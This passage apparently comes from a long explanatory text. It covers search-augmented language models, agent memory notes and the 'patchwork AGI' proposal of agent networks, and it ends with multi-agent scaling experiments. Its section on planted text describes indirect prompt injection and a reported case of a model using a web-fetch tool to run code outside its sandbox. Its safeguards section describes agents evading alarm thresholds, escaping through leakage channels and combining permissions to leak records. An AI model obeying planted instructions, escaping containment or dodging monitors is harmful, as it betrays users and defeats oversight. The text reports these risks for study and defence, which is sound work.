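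*Search From the Start* (2026) revives the older idea with models that learn to search during pretraining. One with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 50.3% on eight ordinary tests before any further training, compared with 51.4% for a standard model of the same size.

### Searching in several steps

A single lookup works when one passage holds the answer and resembles the question. The 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, which have short answers that are very hard to find, meet neither condition. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 of these questions with a fixed library of 100,195 documents, so that every model searches the same pages. Each question needs about six documents as evidence. When the researchers used the whole question as a single search, the top five results included 1.2% of the necessary documents with BM25, a keyword search method, and 14.5% with the best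 embedding model.

A search agent looks for information repeatedly rather than once. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) gave an agent three tools. One runs a keyword search, ranks up to 1,000 documents and shows excerpts from the first five. Another shows more of the ranking, and the third opens a document. The model writes a query, reads the results, then writes a better query or opens a document. After three and a half minutes, the software running the agent blocks the tools and prompts the model to answer. Other agents can also run code or work without a search index. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes one that searches the document files directly with terminal commands.

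The following question is invented, in the style of BrowseComp. A botanist born in a port earned a doctorate in the 1970s under a supervisor who later ran a national herbarium. How many papers did the botanist publish before writing their first book?

| Step | What the library supplies | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A list of people who ran national herbaria | The judgement that few people fit this clue, so the search should start there |
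| 2 | An obituary of one director, naming four doctoral students | The guess that an obituary might name students |
| 3 | Short biographies of the four | The knowledge that two of the birthplaces are ports |
| 4 | A university record that dates one of these two doctorates to 1983 | The decision to check the date, drop this person and go back to the other |
| 5 | The other botanist's list of publications, and a catalogue that dates the first book to 1991 | A count of the papers before 1991, which comes to seven |

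None of these pages contains the number seven. An agent that skipped the fourth step could easily count the wrong person's papers and answer just as confidently.

### The same model with and without search

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, designed to be hard for specialists and hard to answer with a quick web search. Anthropic tested its models on it without tools, and again with web search, page fetching and code. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on KINA, a test of 899 difficult questions from 261 disciplines, in which each model used its own developer's search tool. The scores are percentages.

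| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| KINA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.2 | 58.3 |
| KINA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.9 | 52.5 |
| KINA | GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 50.3 |
| KINA | GPT-5.2 | 39.5 | 43.7 |

Every model's score rose, but none by more than seven points. GPT-5.4's gain is small enough to be due to chance, since Jin and colleagues say their test cannot distinguish scores less than about two points apart.

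In the same table, a weaker model that can search sometimes outscores a stronger one that can't. Claude Opus 5 with tools (63.6) beats Claude Fable 5.1 without them (60.9), so tools made up the four-point gap between those models. Search didn't make up the nine-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, as GPT-5.2 with search (43.7) stays well below GPT-5.4 without it (48.6).

Retrieval can help more when a model lacks the relevant facts. On 250 questions about nuclear fusion, *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports that retrieval raised the score of Gemma 4, a fairly small model, from 34.7 to about 49, while the larger GPT-5.4 gained much less. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models with good retrieval came close to larger ones on answers that cite documents, but model size still mattered on complex or unfamiliar problems.

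The gap is widest on BrowseComp. *BrowseMaster* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero without browsing, while an agent that gave DeepSeek-R1 browsing tools passed 30%. Scores have since risen, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists open-weight models between 44.4% and 91.2%, with Kimi K3 highest. On *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a version with images, GPT-5.2 scored 6% without tools and 39% with them, while people using a browser scored 68%. GPT-5.2 also used a more thorough reasoning mode when it had tools, so the tools may not account for the whole gain.

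BrowseComp meets the criterion that neither part can do the task alone, because the library cannot answer questions and the model can answer almost none without it. But the new ability is mostly access to facts, and it covers one kind of task. Connecting the model to the library adds a few points on the exams, where the difficulty is more in the reasoning.

Live search also makes such scores harder to trust, because some web pages discuss the exam questions. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam, had Claude Opus 5 read every transcript for signs of copying, and marked answers wrong where copying was confirmed.

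### Finding a page and using it

In tests on Chen and colleagues' fixed library, scores depended heavily on which model did the searching. With the same keyword search, Qwen3-32B answered 3.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% and GPT-5 answered 55.9%. GPT-5 searched about 23 times per question, while Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search, although it was instructed to use the tool. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence documents, GPT-4.1's score rose to 93.5% and Qwen3-32B's to 83.3%. Both could answer most of the questions once they had the evidence, so their low scores with search came mostly from not knowing what to look for or not continuing to look.

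Better software around the model closes part of the gap. Hsu and colleagues tuned the keyword search for long documents and let the agent look further down the rankings, and GPT-5's score on the same library rose from 58.3% to 74.6%. Models still differed, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 both ran searches whose rankings contained about 94% of the necessary documents, but Haiku answered 54.8% of the questions and GPT-5.5 answered 83.1%. Part of the reason is that a ranking can run to 1,000 documents and the model looks at only a few of them. Haiku saw excerpts from 58% of the necessary documents, and GPT-5.5 saw excerpts from 74%.

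Very small models may fail even when given the right text. Pandey gave models of up to 7 billion parameters a passage that contained the correct answer. The largest model correctly answered 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong without the passage. It also got wrong 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, perhaps because the extra text distracted it. These figures probably exaggerate the weakness, since Pandey chose passages only because they contained the words of the answer, and a passage containing "1912" may not explain what happened that year. Pandey also counted only exact matches as correct, and a looser standard would raise the 14.6% to about 21%.

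Larger models have a different weakness, which is that they often don't search. *BlindToChange* (2026) tested whether agents notice that the world has changed since their training. On questions that depended on a demise, GPT-5.4 ran no search 58.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.5% of the time. When Gemini did search, it answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. Running GPT-5.4 at high effort raised its search rate to 97.5% and made it the most accurate model in the comparison, so it had the ability but often didn't use it by default.

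Models also commonly call tools they don't need. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that tools gave no consistent gain in accuracy to agents that work with images. Many of the calls only confirmed an answer the model could have reached without them.

### Notes as memory

An agent can also store knowledge for its own later use. At the end of a session it writes notes to a file, such as "this supplier's invoices are in dollars" or "the March figures are wrong, use the corrected sheet". At the start of the next session, the scaffold adds the file to the text the model reads, or the agent searches the notes as it would search the web. Researchers call this external memory. The model's parameters stay fixed, so everything the agent retains between sessions is in the file.

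For facts and decisions, notes can be a good substitute for learning, just as a person who joins a company relies partly on written records. But notes take up space that the model also needs for its work. Anthropic's models read at most a million tokens at a time. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens of notes a day, a year's notes come to 730,000, most of that space. The agent must then either summarise its notes, which loses detail, or search them, which brings back all the problems of retrieval, including the model's failure to search when it should. Long searches already run into this limit. The agents in the *Beam Model Technical Report* discard earlier results when the text gets too long, then continue.

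Notes are probably a poor substitute for practice. Reading a book of good chess positions before each game is not the same as having played for ten years. *AlphaDiana* (2026) gives some evidence for this. It tested agents on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, with and without a library of written procedures, and the procedures rarely improved average accuracy. However, the agents had not written the procedures themselves, and the tasks were short and of a kind that models already know well. Notes should help more with things no training text could contain, like the habits of one company's suppliers.

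A model can also pick up a skill within a single task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model devised a compact algebraic notation for unfamiliar games and built its own tools to play them. Unless the scaffold saves that work, the next run starts without it. A developer could instead retrain the model on its notes, which would be learning in the ordinary sense. But a model that keeps changing after release raises its own safety questions.

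Notes also preserve mistakes. If an agent writes down a wrong conclusion on Monday, it will read it on Tuesday as an established fact.

### False and planted text

A search returns whatever people have published, so the model has to decide what to believe. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tested data-analysis agents whose tools returned false results. The plain agent still succeeded on 80% of 20 tasks, and a version that made a second checking pass succeeded on all of them. When the tools kept returning false results, the checking agent succeeded on 80% of ten tasks. Checking again helps mainly when it produces a different result from the first.

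Planted instructions are a more serious problem. A web page might contain an instruction for any AI that reads it to send the user's files to some address. The model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts it should obey. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was more robust than any earlier Anthropic model on an outside test of such attacks, though this does not mean it is immune.

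A tool meant only for reading the web can also let a model act on it. In internal tests, Anthropic found that a model with a tool for fetching any web address could use public web services to run its own code outside the sealed environment meant to contain it, and could then make any web request. The company now uses a fetching tool that opens only addresses the model has already encountered in search results or on earlier pages.

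### Questions nobody has answered yet

Stored knowledge can't supply an answer that nobody has written down, but it may contain the materials for working one out. When OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, earlier theorems were on record, but proofs that solved those problems were not.

Forecasting is one way to measure what search adds in such cases. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight models 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026, such as whether the first estimate of British growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The models could search only pages from before that date. Always answering "50% likely" scores 50 points, and perfect foresight scores 100.

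Search helped every model, by 3.4 points on average, and the best agent reached 58.4. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of the eight models without tools, at 55.0, but Kimi K3 with search scored 57.2. Kimi gained the most from search, 5.8 points, and was one of the two models that read the most pages. Opus gained 2.4 points and read less than one page per question. On 54 questions that also had a price on the betting site Polymarket, every model without search did worse than the market, while the leading models with search roughly matched it.

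On 76 of the 287 questions, though, the models' forecasts were worse on average than always answering 50%, with or without search. The researchers traced some of the errors to several models giving a launch date from social media more weight than a newer official statement, and to others applying one coin's production schedule to another coin. In another case, the search returned forecasts published before a film opened, all of which overestimated its takings.

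Scientific findings are harder to predict than news events. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models to predict research findings. A Claude Sonnet model scored 0.57 without search and 0.67 with it on yes-or-no questions about findings published after its training ended. It scored 0.58 when search returned only pages from before the finding was published, so nearly all the gain came from looking up the result. Search may have helped Wang and colleagues' agents more because news reports often discuss an election or a company's earnings weeks in advance, while an experiment's outcome is seldom on the web before the experiment is done.

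## The proposal that AGI arrives as a network of agents

A search engine gives a model pages to read. Another agent can give it finished work, such as a tested program or a completed spreadsheet, and may have passed part of the job to a third agent. In December 2025 five researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev and colleagues, proposed that general intelligence might first appear in a network like this while every agent in it still fell short of AGI. Their argument for this patchwork AGI has four premises:

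1. AI agents are good at different things.
2. An agent can split up a task and delegate the parts.
3. Common protocols let agents find and call each other, even if different companies built them.
4. For most tasks, a cheap specialist is better value than the most capable model.

If all four hold, companies and users will keep adding specialist agents and connecting them. The network may then be able to handle every kind of intellectual task, even if no single agent can and nobody planned it.

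Tomašev and colleagues give the example of producing a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. In their view, the system can do financial analysis even though no single agent in it can.

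As described, though, the agents differ mainly in their tools, and one agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could do the whole job. The job would be harder if the report covered 40 companies whose filings ran to 100,000 tokens each. That is 4 million tokens, four times what one of Anthropic's models can read at once. Forty agents could each read one company's filings and send the orchestrator a 2,000-token summary, leaving it only 80,000 tokens to read. But a single agent could also read the filings one after another and keep notes, so the network mostly saves time.

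A better example would involve permissions that nobody can combine. Suppose 40 private companies each let only their own agent see their accounts, and each agent gives outsiders only a few totals. No single agent could write the industry report, however good its model, because the companies would not show it their accounts. A network of agents could, even if they all ran on the same model. The network's advantage would come from who owns the data and would have little to do with intelligence.

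### How agents find and call each other

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI systems to data and tools. A program that offers tools, called a server, sends the agent's scaffold a list of its tools, with each one's name, description in ordinary language and required inputs. The scaffold shows the model this list and forwards the model's requests to the server. Without a shared format, connecting 20 agents to 50 tools could take 1,000 pieces of software, one for each pair. With a shared format it takes 70, one for each agent and each tool.

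Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in 2025, does a similar job between agents. Each agent publishes a short file, called a card, that lists its skills and address. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, answers any questions that come back and receives the result. The two can work together without either exposing its model, tools or instructions.

Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may do as much for general ability as improvements in the agents themselves. They expect the cost of connecting agents to determine how fast the network grows. Businesses took years to reorganise around electricity and computers before productivity rose, and the network will likewise stay sparse if agents remain expensive to connect. If standards cut that cost to almost nothing, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

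The protocols standardise messages without checking whether they are true. An agent's owner writes its card, and can advertise a bad translator as a good one. A protocol that makes an agent easier for others to use also makes it easier to attack. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a deployed agent can persuade other agents or exploit their technical flaws.

### Precedents and rival versions

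The idea that intelligence comes from a society of simpler parts goes back at least to *The Society of Mind*, a 1986 book by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Minsky held that a mind consists of many small processes, or agents, joined "in certain very special ways" (Ananthaswamy, 2026, *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*). None of these agents could think, so their organisation had to supply all the intelligence. The agents in a patchwork AGI are language models that can already draft a legal brief, so it is much harder to say how much their organisation adds.

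The closest precedent is a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler on "comprehensive AI services". Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded job such as translating or designing circuits. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could keep taking on new tasks without any single system pursuing its own goals. People would choose the goals. Drexler saw this as a safer path than building one superintelligent agent. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar collection and worry that dangerous abilities could develop in it before anybody notices.

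Tomašev and colleagues treat people as possible components that fill particular gaps. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give people a much larger part. They argue that human intelligence was never an individual property, and that earlier leaps, such as language and writing, came from new ways of joining minds together. In their example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the accounts' role in the economy, and in that sense the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe. They expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of agents in shifting combinations they call centaurs.

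The proposals also rely on different institutions. Tomašev and colleagues want well-designed markets. Evans and colleagues prefer something closer to courts and bureaucracies, with fixed roles, such as a judge's, that any suitable person or agent can fill. They would have government AI systems audit private ones. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring algorithm for bias. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect AGI to come from societies of agents whose abilities together exceed those of any one model. They say the collective intelligence lies in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold", a passage Neely (2026) quotes in *Agent networks*.

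None of these writers thinks a network must have a single controller. Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow "like a city" and reject the idea of one mind above the rest. Tomašev and colleagues allow that a central orchestrator might assign the work, or that agents might borrow skills directly from each other or buy them on a market.

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), another DeepMind Institute essay, places the network of agents after AGI rather than treating it as the way AGI arrives. The essay describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models, new technical methods, AI that improves AI, and coordination among agents, in which millions of copies of an AGI join together. Mediafax's Romanian summary, *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, also reports Genewein's warnings that coordination may get harder as groups grow and that agents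 may spread false information or collude.

### Gaps that every agent shares

Agents are clearly good at different things. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a scaffold written for one field builds in that field's procedures and can make the agent worse at everything else. But a network can make up for one agent's weakness only if another agent in it can do the task. The six models in Epoch AI's November test had much the same weaknesses in research, and the nine from the humanoid robot test would probably not have completed the laundry task even if pooled.

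Agents built on the same few models are especially likely to have the same gaps. DeepMind researchers who study delegation call this reliance on a few models "cognitive monoculture", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*. They worry that one vulnerability could disable large parts of a network. Giving the agents different scaffolds and private data would make them less alike, but it would not teach them skills that the underlying models lack.

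The need to check results also limits delegation. The same researchers consider current methods inadequate and propose that an agent should hand over a task only if somebody can verify the result. If a task is too subjective or complex to check, the agent should break it into smaller parts until each is checkable. This works well for software with tests or a proof that a program can verify, but badly for a question such as whether a company should enter the Brazilian market. An agent could check the sales figures and the tax rules separately and still have no way to check the judgement that combines them. An orchestrator can't tell good work from bad if checking takes as much skill as doing the work and it lacks that skill. So delegation should extend a network's abilities most in mathematics and programming, where single models are already strongest.

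Agents might also fail to divide up the work without a manager. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) gives a mathematical model of when roles form by themselves. Agents that share a codebase or a queue of tasks get in each other's way when they all do the same thing. They gain by doing different things, which reinforces their roles, but the roles last only if this feedback is strong enough. In the model, crude agents can sustain "a coder and a reviewer, not an organization". If this theoretical result about simplified agents carries over to real ones, a network could organise itself in a complicated way only when its members were already quite capable.

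The price advantage of specialists may matter less over time. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of Genewein's essay, reports a projection that a task needing $1 billion of computing today could cost $1,000 in ten years, a fall of about fourfold a year. Suppose a general model does a job for $4 and a specialist does it for $1. If both prices fall fourfold a year, after five years they are 0.4 cents and 0.1 cents, and the saving on a single job would not cover the cost of finding the specialist and checking its work. A company that bought a billion such jobs a year would still save about $3 million. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to stay slightly cheaper even if the best models become much cheaper, and that may be enough for large buyers to keep using them.

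Even a network of thousands of specialists would face tasks that nobody had built a specialist for. People routinely do unfamiliar intellectual work, so an AGI must be able to as well. Drexler's answer is a service that develops new services, and patchwork AGI needs something like it. A system that could build a competent specialist for any new task would itself be very general.

### One general model, or a very good manager

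Specialist agents are also less useful if general models are nearly as good at everything. Some academics think single systems have already reached AGI. In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). By their standard, a network of agents can no longer get there first. Under stricter definitions it still could, but this becomes less likely as single models improve.

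A made-up example shows how quickly. The numbers are the percentage of jobs of each kind that an agent completes correctly.

| Agent | Contracts | Code | Medical scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract specialist | 90 | 30 | 20 |
| Code specialist | 20 | 90 | 30 |
| Scan specialist | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| General model | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Each specialist alone succeeds 47% of the time on average. An orchestrator that always picks the right specialist succeeds 90% of the time, while a wrong choice succeeds 25% of the time on average. If the orchestrator chooses correctly with probability r, the network succeeds 25 + 65r percent of the time. To beat the general model, the orchestrator has to choose correctly more than 85% of the time, or 97% if the general model improves to 88%.

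A network could include the general model and give the specialists only the jobs they do better. If well run, it would never do worse than its best member. In the example, though, the general model would account for 80 of the 90 points, so the result would be one general system with some helpers.

A similar doubt applies to the orchestrator. To commission the financial report, Agent A must be able to identify what the report should contain, choose a suitable agent for each part and check that the results make sense together. An orchestrator that could do this for any task would be close to an AGI by itself, and the other agents would be its tools. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might suddenly become an AGI when somebody introduces a smarter orchestration framework. That possibility supports the critics, because the decisive ability would then be in one component, which its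 developer could test before release.

Defenders can answer that organisations often do things their managers could not do or even explain. According to Neely, Bratton and colleagues make a version of this argument, holding that the software coordinating several models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. But a company's employees already have general intelligence, and they notice when an instruction makes no sense and ask about it. It is unclear whether good procedures can produce general ability from members that lack it. An experimenter could test this by replacing the orchestrator with a weaker model while keeping the team, then restoring the orchestrator and weakening the team. If the system lost its range of abilities only in the first case, the orchestrator was supplying it.

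Evans and colleagues also report a finding that weakens the case for needing a network, although they don't present it that way. They found that the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 contained debates among several viewpoints that questioned and corrected each other. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and rewarding a base model only for correct answers made the behaviour more common. The researchers then prompted for more of this conversation and concluded that it causes the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. A single model may therefore get some of the benefit of a team without one. Separate agents could still supply facts or permissions that the model lacks, which these viewpoints cannot do because they all come from one set of parameters.

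### What the people in the network supply

Tomašev and colleagues accept that a patchwork AGI might include people, who could provide legal standing, trusted relationships or physical work, perhaps without knowing what the whole system was doing. How much this matters depends on what the people do. A notary who stamps a contract adds legal force but no reasoning, whereas a lawyer who rewrites it does intellectual work that an AGI should be able to do itself. Tomašev and colleagues use a weaker sense of AGI for networks, which allows for the notary because the agents would still be in charge.

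Their economic argument is hard to reconcile with this. They describe a mature economy of agents in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification". If people still assigned the tasks and decided whether the results were good, they would be supplying the judgement that critics say the agents lack. Such a network would be extremely useful, but it would not be an AGI even in the weaker sense.

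This is not a problem for Evans and colleagues, who think intelligence is always a joint product of many minds. Their position is consistent, but it makes general intelligence common, since a large company or a university already has it.

### Recognising a patchwork AGI

The main sign would be success at tasks that no member can do alone. Tomašev and colleagues also propose watching the structure of the network. An overseer could draw each agent as a point and each message or payment as a line, then look for groups that interact heavily and stay together over time. Such a group might be becoming what they call an intelligence core. A payroll department's agents would also form a stable, busy cluster, so this pattern alone proves very little. It would be more worrying if the cluster also acquired computing power and its success rate on difficult tasks suddenly rose.

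Agents complicate this kind of monitoring because their owners can delete, copy and restart them, and they can create further agents. A cluster might keep its ability even after all its members had been replaced. Tomašev and colleagues also expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed alarm threshold. They therefore recommend that overseers keep the measures secret and change them, as financial auditors do.

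Even good monitoring might not show when AGI arrived. A company releases a model at a particular time, but a network has no release. It may gain skills one at a time as developers add agents, and it may lose an ability overnight if a specialist that everyone relied on goes offline or raises its price. The network also has no clear boundary, so two observers who drew it in different places could disagree about what the network could do. Schneider's megasystems present the same difficulty. A new orchestrator could make the change abrupt, but people might work out the date only afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues describe an AGI of this sort as a "state of affairs".

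### Safeguards and the later version

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of safeguards, because Tomašev and colleagues doubt that any one would be enough. First, agents would trade in a partly sealed market whose operators control its channels to the outside world. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, harmful side effects would cost money, and sudden surges of activity would trigger an automatic halt. Second, every agent would have to meet minimum standards for alignment, resistance to manipulation and safe shutdown before joining. Third, human overseers, helped by software, would watch for signs like those above and investigate failures. Fourth, governments and insurers outside the market would supply liability rules, risk-based premiums and limits on how much power a group of agents could accumulate.

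The plan works best for a market that somebody runs, while the hypothesis concerns a network that forms without anyone in charge. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, which they call the "leakage problem". Agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, but they could escape through any channel that lets them do so. The plan also needs some central enforcement, which powerful people or the agents themselves could take over. Tomašev and colleagues still think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can read the messages between agents more easily than they can interpret the calculations inside a single model.

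Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that agents which are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group, so checking them one at a time is not enough to make a network safe. For example, an agent that can read medical records but cannot send anything could leak them by working with an agent that can send email. They also show that no algorithm can predict, for every agent with access to a general-purpose computer, whether it will run a program equivalent to some dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, prediction becomes possible in principle but intractable in general. These results rule out a checker that works on every agent, but an engineer can still make a particular network much safer, for instance by never connecting those two agents.

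*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* concludes that no monitor or firewall it considers for agent networks is mature enough for confident use. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, suggests a simpler measure, in which each company names one executive responsible for its whole agent system, including the connections between its parts. That could work inside a company, but it would not cover a patchwork of agents that spans a hundred companies.

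The DeepMind team seems to have revised its proposal since. A Russian news report from 1 December 2026, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, describes three layers: detection, containment and accountability. Market design, which used to come first, is not among them, although the short report may have left it out. Containment now includes splitting networks into isolated segments and running especially dangerous operations in protected environments. Accountability means deciding whether the model's developer, the agent's owner or the organisation that connected the agents is responsible for harm.

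The researchers acknowledge that the infrastructure for all this does not yet exist on the necessary scale. People can copy or forge agents' identifiers, and monitoring every interaction may cost too much. The researchers also acknowledge that there is no convincing evidence that any network has the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence, and that AGI could arrive as a single model instead. They argue for preparing anyway, because agent systems are already becoming more complex and the rules would be hard to add once a network had become too capable for its existing controls.

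## What adding agents does in controlled tests

A patchwork AGI would need a group of agents that can do things no member can do alone. Researchers can test for this on a small scale by giving the same tasks to one agent and to several. The informative experiments also give the single agent and the group the same computing budget.

### Votes and shared mistakes

The simplest way to combine agents is to let them vote. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right 0.6³, or 21.6%, of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, of the time. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that as such a group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right, but almost certain to be wrong if each member is right less than half the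 time.

| Members | Majority right if each member is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each member is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When a question has many possible answers, a vote can be right even if most agents are wrong. If 40% of the agents give the right number and the rest scatter over dozens of wrong ones, the right number still gets the most votes.

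Real agents' mistakes are related, though. The statistician Leslie Kish dealt with the same problem in surveys, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do. Let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always right or wrong together). Averaging N independent estimates divides their variance by N. Correlation makes the variance of the average 1 + (N − 1)ρ times larger than that, so the group is worth only this many independent members:

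N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, ten agents count as 3.6 independent agents, a hundred as 4.8 and a thousand as 5.0. The effective size stays below 1/ρ, or 5 here, however many agents join. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five independent members is right 68% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 independent members.

Effective size gives only an approximate accuracy, because the result depends on how the members share their errors. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, assume that all members give the same answer on a fraction ρ of questions and answer independently on the rest. At ρ = 0.2, a very large group whose members are each right 60% of the time would be right on 60% of the questions they answer identically and nearly all the others, or 92% overall. That is much higher than the 68% estimated from effective size,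 but adding members can't raise it further.

Copies of one model share errors because they have the same parameters and usually read nearly the same prompt. Their answers differ mainly because the program samples tokens at random from the model's probabilities. If training led the model to give a common misconception a probability of 70%, each copy will repeat it 70% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 copies will almost certainly choose it. More samples identify the model's most probable answer more reliably, but they don't make that answer more likely to be correct. Giving the copies different roles or scaffolds adds no knowledge that the model lacks.

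Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how strong this effect is. Groups of up to 30 copies answered questions separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own twice. On MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, the copies' agreement before any discussion was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.97. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems, it rose from 0.51 before the discussion to 0.78 after.

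Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the correlation in a group of N agents as ρ = cN^(−β). If β is above zero, agents become less correlated as the group grows, and each new one increases the group's effective size. If β is zero, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. In the debates, β was about zero on every test, which limited the effective size to about 1.2 on MMLU-Hard, where c was 0.85, and about 1.8 on GSM-Hard, however many copies took part. When the copies on GSM-Hard revised their answers without seeing each other's, β was about 0.25, and 30 copies had an effective size of about six.

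These figures measure how varied the answers were, so 30 agents that agree on the right answer also count as roughly one. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured the correlation in whether agents answered correctly, and on that measure they found a fixed ceiling in every condition. Of the changes they tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the ceiling. Most of the models were small, and they answered short questions without tools.

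### One agent against four kinds of team

Agents normally use tools over many steps, which gives a team more to divide up than an exam question does. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, from Google and MIT, compared five architectures on such tasks:

- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: several agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
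- Centralised: a coordinator assigns parts of the job, checks the results and combines them.
- Decentralised: the agents debate until they reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: a coordinator runs the team, and the workers can also message each other.

The researchers tested five architectures with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and with eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. Every architecture had the same tools and task prompts. The reasoning budget averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, so agents in a team had to share the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

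The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team. On financial analysis, for example, the centralised team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28 points, or 80.8% in relative terms.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
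| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Debating teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged over all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team, the change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis suited a team because its parts hardly depend on each other. One agent read regulatory news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent that read the same sources one at a time ran out of budget before covering enough of them. The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. The team assigned the recipe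 to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. Two of the three jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up the budget.

Agents spend a growing share of their work on messages as a team grows. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these figures in which the number of turns grows as team size to the power of 1.724. The curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents, so a budget of 4,800 tokens would leave about 30 tokens per turn, roughly one sentence.

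Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a centralised team. These figures, drawn from the agents' working records, estimate how much extra work the coordination failures caused. The teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as the single agent. The difference between the two designs is still plausible, because a coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. Only 8.3% of the centralised teams' outputs left out necessary context, against 24.1% for independent agents.

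#### The 45% threshold

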